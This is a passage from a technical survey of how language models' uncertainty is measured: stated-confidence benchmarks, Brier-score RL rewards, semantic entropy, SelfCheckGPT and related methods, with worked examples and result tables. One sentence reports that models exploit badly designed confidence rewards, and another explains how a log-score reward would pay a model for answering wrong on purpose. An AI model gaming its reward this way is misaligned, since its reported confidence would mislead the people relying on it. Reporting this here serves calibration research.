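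Better calibration did not always mean better ranking of answers by confidence. Tian and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the share of answers kept, with the most confident kept first, and measured the area under the curve. On the science questions, the area was 0.820 for agreement among samples and 0.815 for four guesses. Claude 1, from Anthropic, gained little from being asked to state its confidence, and its calibration error on the science questions rose from 0.216 to 0.265 when it gave one guess with a probability.

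Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion, largely because they used harder material. They tested five models on eight datasets, covering subjects that included arithmetic, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, as people tend to do. GPT-4 did best, with an average calibration error of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3 had an error of 0.520 and an AUROC of 0.513, barely above chance.

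The paper also compared five prompts. Two were the plain request and a version of the several-guesses prompt. The other three asked the model to reason first, to judge its answer in a fresh conversation, or to give confidences for each reasoning step, which were then multiplied together. No prompt was best in every test. Judging the answer in a fresh conversation improved GPT-4's results most consistently, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

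When GPT-4 reasoned before answering school mathematics problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence could not help identify the wrong answers because it was the same for all of them.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen later models in July 2026. The first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

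- Spatial questions, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
- Calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

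The prompt calls for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times, and the table gives the averages.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| *Human tester (one run)* | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
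| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
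| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 has a better Brier score only before rounding, and its lead is smaller than the variation between runs for either model. A smoothed calibration error, which doesn't use bins, shows a clearer difference, at 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

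Five models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. The guesser is wrong three times in four, which makes its results fairly predictable and keeps its Brier score low. It is more informative to compare each model with one that states its own average accuracy *a* every time, which would score *a*(1 − *a*). Claude Opus 4.1 would get 0.220 that way and actually scored 0.191, so its stated confidence did add information, even though it lost to the random guesser. Claude Sonnet 4 would get 0.244 and scored 0.251. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would get 0.247 and scored 0.367, so its users would be much better off ignoring the stated numbers. The same comparison separates the two models tied at the top. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the score it would get by always stating its average accuracy by 0.079, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so by 0.040, because more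 of Gemini's good score came from accuracy.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same release. The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker. GPT-5's low setting scored 0.141, its standard setting 0.117 and its high setting 0.121, and the gap between the last two is well within the variation between runs.

The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it can't show how well people do in general. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because some models declined to quote copyrighted books and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions.

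The multiple-choice format also matters. On the unknowable questions, the models usually stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often, which suggests that the options contained clues. An open question has no options, and the person asking it has no obvious figure to give the model for a pure guess.

### Harder questions and newer models

A model that is well calibrated on one test may be poorly calibrated on another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lead ConfidenceBench, but in figures from February 2026 for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, they had calibration errors of 46% and 50% respectively. Scale AI, which publishes the results, takes the square root of the average squared gap, so the figures aren't directly comparable with an ECE, though the difference is too large for the formula to explain. Some of it may come from faulty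 labels, since the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the reference answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on forecasting, using 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.120. GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting had comparable accuracy but a calibration error of 0.395, so more reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. Only one of the five models did better than always predicting the base rate.

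Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90%, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. When it stated a confidence in the 80s, it was right only 65% of the time. The grading program somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence because it marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

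Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested stated confidence on far harder problems. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before trying. After they removed unsuitable entries, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model settled only nine, or 10%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than saying 50% every time. The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 3 of the 8 problems to which it had given probabilities in the 80s, and 2 of the 42 in the 50s. With only nine successes, several of which share an argument, that AUROC is a rough estimate. Like P(IK), these probabilities are also forecasts of whether the model can answer a question, not its confidence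 in a finished answer.

### Rewarding an honest probability

When companies use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, they usually base the reward on correctness instead of human ratings, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a solid solution, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model sounds confident or hesitant.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence *q*, then subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

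$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

Suppose the answer has a true probability *p* of being correct. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is −*q*². The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

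The second term is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model scores highest on average by stating the true probability. If *p* is 0.6, the average score is 0.36 for stating 0.6, 0.27 for stating 0.9 and 0.20 for stating 1. When *q* = *p*, the average score is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than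 about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties avoids this if the reward for correctness is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be justified. The last two columns of the table below show averages over six other datasets.

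| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration on the training task became almost perfect, while accuracy fell by about one point. On other datasets, the average calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. In the model trained only for correctness, the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers on the training task slightly better than the new stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. These averages therefore already contained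 information about which answers were more likely to be correct, but their calibration error of 0.36 was too high for them to be read as probabilities of correctness.

Later work adjusts the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a broader family of rewards, in which the bonus for a correct answer can depend on the stated confidence. It finds that models exploit badly designed versions on practical datasets, so the proof about bounded penalties matters in practice.

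### Whether the number reflects anything inside the model

A model can write "90%" simply because that text is a likely continuation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt. Their data support this concern. The prompt defines 25 as a random guess, and the models give about 25 on unknowable questions, even though their accuracy on those questions is higher. The models still need some evidence to decide when to write 25, but the number itself comes from the prompt. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities. Explicitly asking the model to reflect its internal probabilities doesn't reliably help either.

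The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* examines the internal state of Google's Gemma 3 27B at the line break directly after the answer. A model processes each token using only the text before it, so at the line break it has no information that a request for confidence will follow. If the model made up the number only when asked, its internal state there should contain nothing useful for producing that number.

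The researchers took the model's internal state at the line break from a low-confidence answer and substituted it at the same point in a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, though the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused only a small general disturbance, and changing the token after the line break had no such effect. The stored state also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. So the model forms some assessment of its answer before anyone asks for one. Other influences may also affect the stated confidence, because restoring this one state after the researchers had scrambled the answer only partly restored the confidence.

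A model's stated confidence may reflect something other than whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares stated confidence with whether a model abstains when later given the chance, and argues that confidence is more closely tied to that choice than to correctness. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small group of model components that raise stated confidence. When the researchers substituted different answers, these components responded in much the same way to right and wrong ones. Adjusting only the ten most influential components greatly improved calibration.

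*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the problem as a "readout failure", meaning that the model contains useful information about its errors but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. The training results fit this account. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Careful prompting is thus a poor substitute for training on right and wrong answers. For models that users can't retrain, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* recommends using stated confidence to rank answers rather than reading it as a probability, and only after a check on separate data has shown that it tracks correctness.

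## From 2023: comparing several sampled answers by meaning

Another way to score an answer from text alone is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. They should mostly agree if the model has learned the fact well, and they tend to differ if it is guessing. Tian and colleagues used agreement scores of this kind as a baseline for GPT-4.

Deciding when two answers agree is the hard part. Suppose a user asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, and no two answers have the same wording. Six mean Canberra ("Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and so on), three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. If every distinct string counts as a separate answer, each has a share of 1/10 and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural, about 1.44 bits.) Ten answers naming ten different cities would have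 the same entropy, so this measure can't distinguish a model that is unsure about the capital from one that only varies its phrasing.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced *semantic entropy*, which groups the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

The method samples several answers, usually ten, from one unmodified model, then tests whether pairs of answers entail each other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A smaller language model called DeBERTa, trained for this task, classifies the relation between two answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software puts the question in front of each answer, because "Canberra" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other.

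The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. The probability of a group *C* is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_C p(C \mid x)\,\log p(C \mid x)$$

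When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace *p(C | x)*. This black-box version is called discrete semantic entropy. For the ten answers, it is calculated as follows.

| Meaning | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

Grouping lowers the entropy from 2.30 to 0.90 nats. The remaining 0.90 comes entirely from disagreement about which city is the capital.

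In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy by averaging −log *p(C | x)* over the groups with equal weight, so a meaning that came up once counted as much as one that came up six times. On the ten answers, this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. A 2024 version by the same research group, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML), weights each group by its probability, as in the table. The group's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reports that the new weighting gave much better results.

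The method can sort answers into too many groups or too few. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. OATML describes a case with too few groups, in which the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames and the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

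Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment test against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two datasets and found it was correct at least 92% of the time. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61% because many of the answers were nonsense.

### Tests on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which provides no supporting text, and CoQA, which asks about a paragraph the model can read. With the largest model they tested (30 billion parameters), semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-normalised predictive entropy, which ignores meaning, reached 0.80 and 0.75, and counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for questions it got right.

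A gain of two or three hundredths is small, but OATML later found bugs in the 2023 code that had made the results much worse.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported a larger test. It aimed to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D. The definition excludes confident errors, which semantic entropy can't detect.

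The researchers used six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 400 test questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. They withheld the reference passages that come with some datasets because the models made too few mistakes when given them. For each question, they sampled one answer at temperature 0.1 to mark as right or wrong, and ten more at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. GPT-3.5 did the entailment tests and GPT-4 marked the answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

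| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Discrete semantic entropy did about as well as the version that uses token probabilities, so users who can't get these probabilities from closed models lose little by using it. The performance of semantic entropy also varied little between model families and sizes, with average scores from 0.78 to 0.81.

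Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds. That inference depends on the quality of the classifier, which had only 400 training examples per dataset. The models also had to answer from memory, which probably made confabulation more common than if they had been given the passages.

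### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography contains many claims, and two biographies of the same person rarely cover the same ones in the same order. Comparing whole passages would therefore show disagreement even if every claim in both were true. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by scoring each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the passage into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be an answer.
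3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

They also loosened the entailment test for these short answers. Two answers now share a meaning if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would match.

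The test used GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy ranked the claims better than either an adapted P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once users rejected more than a fifth of the claims. With so few people and claims, these results are less certain than those for short answers. The researchers say that most errors came from the second step, because the generated questions sometimes missed the point of the claim.

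Even when the original claim is included among the answers, the score only loosely reflects whether the new answers support it. Suppose the biography gives a birth year of 1948 and all three new answers give 1950. The split is three to one, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. The entropy is the same if two of the new answers give 1948 and one gives 1950, although most of the new answers now agree with the claim.

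Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, avoid this problem by comparing every sentence of the original passage directly with the new samples. With *N* samples, the score for sentence *rᵢ* is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

where *Sⁿ* is the *n*-th sampled passage and an entailment model supplies the probability. Another version prompts ChatGPT to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The other three versions measure text similarity, generate quiz questions about the passage, or count words. Flagging a sentence by its rarest word across the samples worked surprisingly well for such a simple method.

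The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand, finding only 27% accurate. They compared each passage with 20 new samples. The first two columns of results in the table below show the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score picks out one kind of sentence. For a random score, this area equals that kind's share of the data. The last column shows the correlation with human ratings of whole passages. All figures are multiplied by 100.

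| Score | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation, whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Samples, compared by an entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Samples, compared by ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| First paragraph of the Wikipedia article, compared by ChatGPT | 93.6 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

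A random score would get 73.0, so the figure of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. Comparing sentences with samples was still clearly better than using GPT-3's own token probabilities. In the last row, a single reliable paragraph replaces the samples, which barely helped in finding inaccurate sentences but helped a good deal in confirming accurate ones.

### Similarity graphs and the share that agrees

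Lin and colleagues treat the *m* sampled answers as points in a graph and connect each pair with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how similar they are. The weight can come from an entailment model, averaged over both directions, or from the overlap in words. Their *degree score* is the average dissimilarity:

$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}$$

If two answers to the Australian question have a similarity of 1 when they are in the same group and 0 otherwise, the double sum is 6² + 3² + 1² = 46 and the score is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. This score is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, are in different groups.

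The *eigenvalue score* is a graded count of meanings. With *W* as the matrix of weights and *D* as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, it uses the eigenvalues *λ* of the graph's normalised Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k)$$

When every weight is 0 or 1, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and the rest are 1, so the ten answers score exactly 3. Weights between 0 and 1 give intermediate counts, so two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings. In real examples, ten answers about which band Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters belonged to scored slightly above 2, while ten about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6.

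On TriviaQA questions answered by the first LLaMA model, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 85.3 for the degree score and 79.2 for semantic entropy, out of a possible 87.0. With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 94.0 compared with 93.1. The similarity measure mattered more than the graph formula. Measuring only whether answers contradict each other worked less well than measuring entailment, because vague answers don't contradict anything. For example, when a model gave ten mostly useless explanations of why a plague devastated Athens, the contradiction-based score showed low uncertainty.

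Semantic entropy, the degree score and the eigenvalue score are all question-level. A user who receives "Sydney" sees the same 0.90, 0.54 or 3 as one who receives "Canberra". The graph also gives a score for each answer, its average similarity to all the samples:

$$C_{\text{Deg}}(x, s_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}$$

With weights of 0 and 1, this is the share of samples that agree with the answer, counting the answer itself. It is 0.6 for each Canberra answer, 0.3 for each Sydney answer and 0.1 for the one Melbourne answer.

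How much can an answer-specific score add? Lin and colleagues' tables give the area that a perfect score of each type would reach.

| Model and dataset | Average accuracy | Perfect question-level score | Perfect answer-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Natural Questions | 23.6 | 47.7 | 57.7 |
| OPT, TriviaQA | 25.8 | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 62.7 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 87.4 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

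When weak models give both right and wrong answers to the same question, even a perfect question-level score does much worse than a perfect score for each answer. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, the difference nearly disappears, which helps explain why the measured gains from scoring answers separately were often small.

### When the share works as a probability

An agreement share of 0.6 doesn't guarantee a 60% chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated for this kind of share, but they measured only the most common meaning for each question. Their results therefore don't show that less common answers with a share of 0.3, like "Sydney", are right 30% of the time.

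The researchers also tested their theory's requirement that a model can predict its own answers in advance. They took base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small set of added weights to predict the distribution over the meanings of the model's answers directly from the question. The questions were school mathematics problems, answered in three styles: a bare answer, a sentence, or worked reasoning. Where the added weights predicted the distribution well, the agreement share was also well calibrated. The test uses only the model's own samples, so a developer could judge whether calibration is likely before collecting any correct answers. So far the evidence for the test comes from one model family and one dataset.

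The share can also be too low as a measure of confidence in the most common answer. Suppose a model reasons through a problem ten times, reaching the right result in six attempts and making a different mistake in each of the other four. The share of 0.6 is how often a single attempt succeeds, but the most common answer deserves much higher confidence. This is why base models that reason through mathematics problems look underconfident.

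The sampling temperature also affects the measured uncertainty. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would produce them with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so it would appear far more certain. The theory concerns the model's unaltered probabilities, those at a temperature of 1. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5, so the best temperature for ranking questions may not be the best one for calibration.

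For chat models, it is safer to use the share only to rank answers until someone has checked it against labelled answers. For example, the agreement scores that Tian and colleagues computed for GPT-4 were badly calibrated on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues show that simple recalibration on labelled data can make agreement scores match the observed accuracy.

### Degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy treats any two groups as equally different, so "apple" is as different from "Granny Smith" as it is from "house". *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the groups with a matrix of graded similarities.

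Their best version scores each direction of each pair as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and adds the two directions to get a weight. It then applies a heat kernel, *K = e^(−tL)*, where *L* = *D* − *W* is the unnormalised Laplacian of the graph. The kernel also makes two answers similar if they are connected through a third, and *t* sets how far this spreads. If *t* is too large, all the answers look alike and the entropy falls to almost zero. After scaling the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the method computes the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics, from its eigenvalues:

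$$\text{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If one sample is "1998" and another is "1 October 1998", semantic entropy puts them in two equal groups and gives 0.69 nats. A scaled matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.33. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix always reproduces semantic entropy exactly. For the ten Australian answers, entering 0.1 for each pair with the same meaning and 0 elsewhere gives nonzero eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.90.

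Kernel Language Entropy outperformed the other methods in most head-to-head comparisons across 60 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences (BioASQ) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Google queries (NQ) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
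| School mathematics (SVAMP) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Graded similarity improved on semantic entropy for all five datasets, but P(True) did nearly as well on four of them, with differences no larger than the reported margins of 0.02 to 0.03. Farquhar and colleagues had found that P(True) was far behind on average but improved with model size, and the model tested here was the largest LLaMA 2. Kernel Language Entropy still gives one score per question.

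### Meanings missing from the sample

Ten samples can miss meanings that the model would produce occasionally, and every missed meaning makes it look more certain than it is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see from how many they have seen only once. If *k* is the number of meanings found, *n* the number of samples and *f₁* the number of meanings that appear exactly once, the estimated total is

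$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For the ten answers, *k* is 3 and only Melbourne appears once, so the estimate is 30/9, or 3.33 meanings. The formula divides by zero if every answer has a different meaning, so McCabe and colleagues use the eigenvalue score in that case. Otherwise, they take the larger of the two estimates.

To correct the entropy, they multiply each share *p* by *k/Ŝ*, the estimated fraction of meanings found. They then divide each term by the chance that the meaning would appear in the sample at all:

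$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i}{1-(1-\tilde p_i)^n}, \qquad \tilde p_i = \frac{k}{\hat S}\,p_i$$

The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. Most of the increase comes from Melbourne, because a meaning with a probability of 0.09 would be missing from about 39% of ten-answer samples.

The researchers tested this on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four datasets. They treated semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and token probabilities as the true value, although even 100 samples can miss rare meanings. The corrected estimate from ten samples was closer to this value than the standard one for every combination of model and dataset. On BioASQ, where questions can have many valid answers, the correction reduced the mean squared error for Google's Gemma-3 from 1.79 to 0.69.

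A more accurate entropy estimate is not necessarily the best detector of wrong answers. In McCabe and colleagues' ranking by AUROC, the corrected entropy beat the other versions of semantic entropy, but the estimated number of meanings, the eigenvalue score and Kernel Language Entropy all ranked higher. These three also ranked above semantic nearest neighbour entropy, a 2025 method that uses pairwise similarities without forming groups, but it was unclear which of the three was best. The ranking is based on how often each method outperformed the others, not by how much, so some of the differences may be small.

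*SENECA* (2026), which proposes another estimator for small samples, notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. The estimate can also be too high instead of too low if the entailment test splits one meaning into two groups, and adjusting for unseen meanings then raises it further.

### Adding token probabilities back in

Agreement and token probability can each catch errors that the other misses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) combines them in a family of methods called CoCoA. The main version multiplies an uncertainty *u(s)* from the token probabilities of the delivered answer by its average dissimilarity to *m* samples:

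$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(s) = u(s)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - w(s, s_j)\big)$$

In the earlier token-probability example, the one-word answer "Sydney" had a probability of 0.30 and the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" had 0.23. Their negative log-probabilities are 1.20 and 1.47, so the wrong answer has the lower uncertainty by that measure. Suppose that 70% of the samples disagree with "Sydney" and 40% disagree with "Canberra". Multiplying each negative log-probability by its disagreement rate gives 0.84 for "Sydney" and 0.59 for "Canberra", so the right answer now has the lower uncertainty. This is a response-level score because both factors depend on the delivered answer.

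Multiplying works better than adding when *u* is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. On French-to-English translation with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the prediction rejection ratio was 0.712 for the product and 0.239 for the sum. A likely reason is that *u* for a long sentence can be many times larger than the dissimilarity, which never exceeds 1, and so dominates the sum. When *u* was a length-normalised score instead, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.735 and 0.737.

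Because CoCoA multiplies by the dissimilarity, its uncertainty is zero whenever every sample agrees with the answer, however improbable the tokens were. It therefore can't flag an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### The cost of extra answers

Scoring one answer this way means generating several more and comparing them. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair needs two entailment tests. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group avoids most of these tests. In the Australian example, no answer needs more than three comparisons. OATML considers about five samples enough and estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. For the experiments in *SENECA*, generating the answers took 30 to 35 hours of graphics-processor time, and grouping them took about three days on an ordinary processor.

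Fewer samples are often enough for ranking. Lin and colleagues got good results with three, and Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond ten. Manakul and colleagues, using ChatGPT as the judge, found that going from 20 samples to 4 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 78.3 to 76.5. Estimating the entropy itself takes more samples. McCabe and colleagues found that using ten clearly underestimated it.

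Long answers take far more computation to check. A GPT-4 biography in Farquhar and colleagues' test contained about seven claims, and each claim needed 18 new answers, so checking one biography took nearly 130. *SelfCheckGPT* needs only 20 new passages, but comparing each of a passage's eight or so sentences with all 20 takes about 160 judgements. A model that reasons before answering has to repeat its reasoning for every sample. Researchers have therefore trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states, which avoids the extra samples.

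## From 2023: reading uncertainty from the model's internal states

A model computes many intermediate values to produce each token, and some of them may indicate that an answer is wrong even when the text doesn't. Methods that use these values are white-box, so they suit open models and companies that run their own models. Their advantage is that most need only the answer the user already has.

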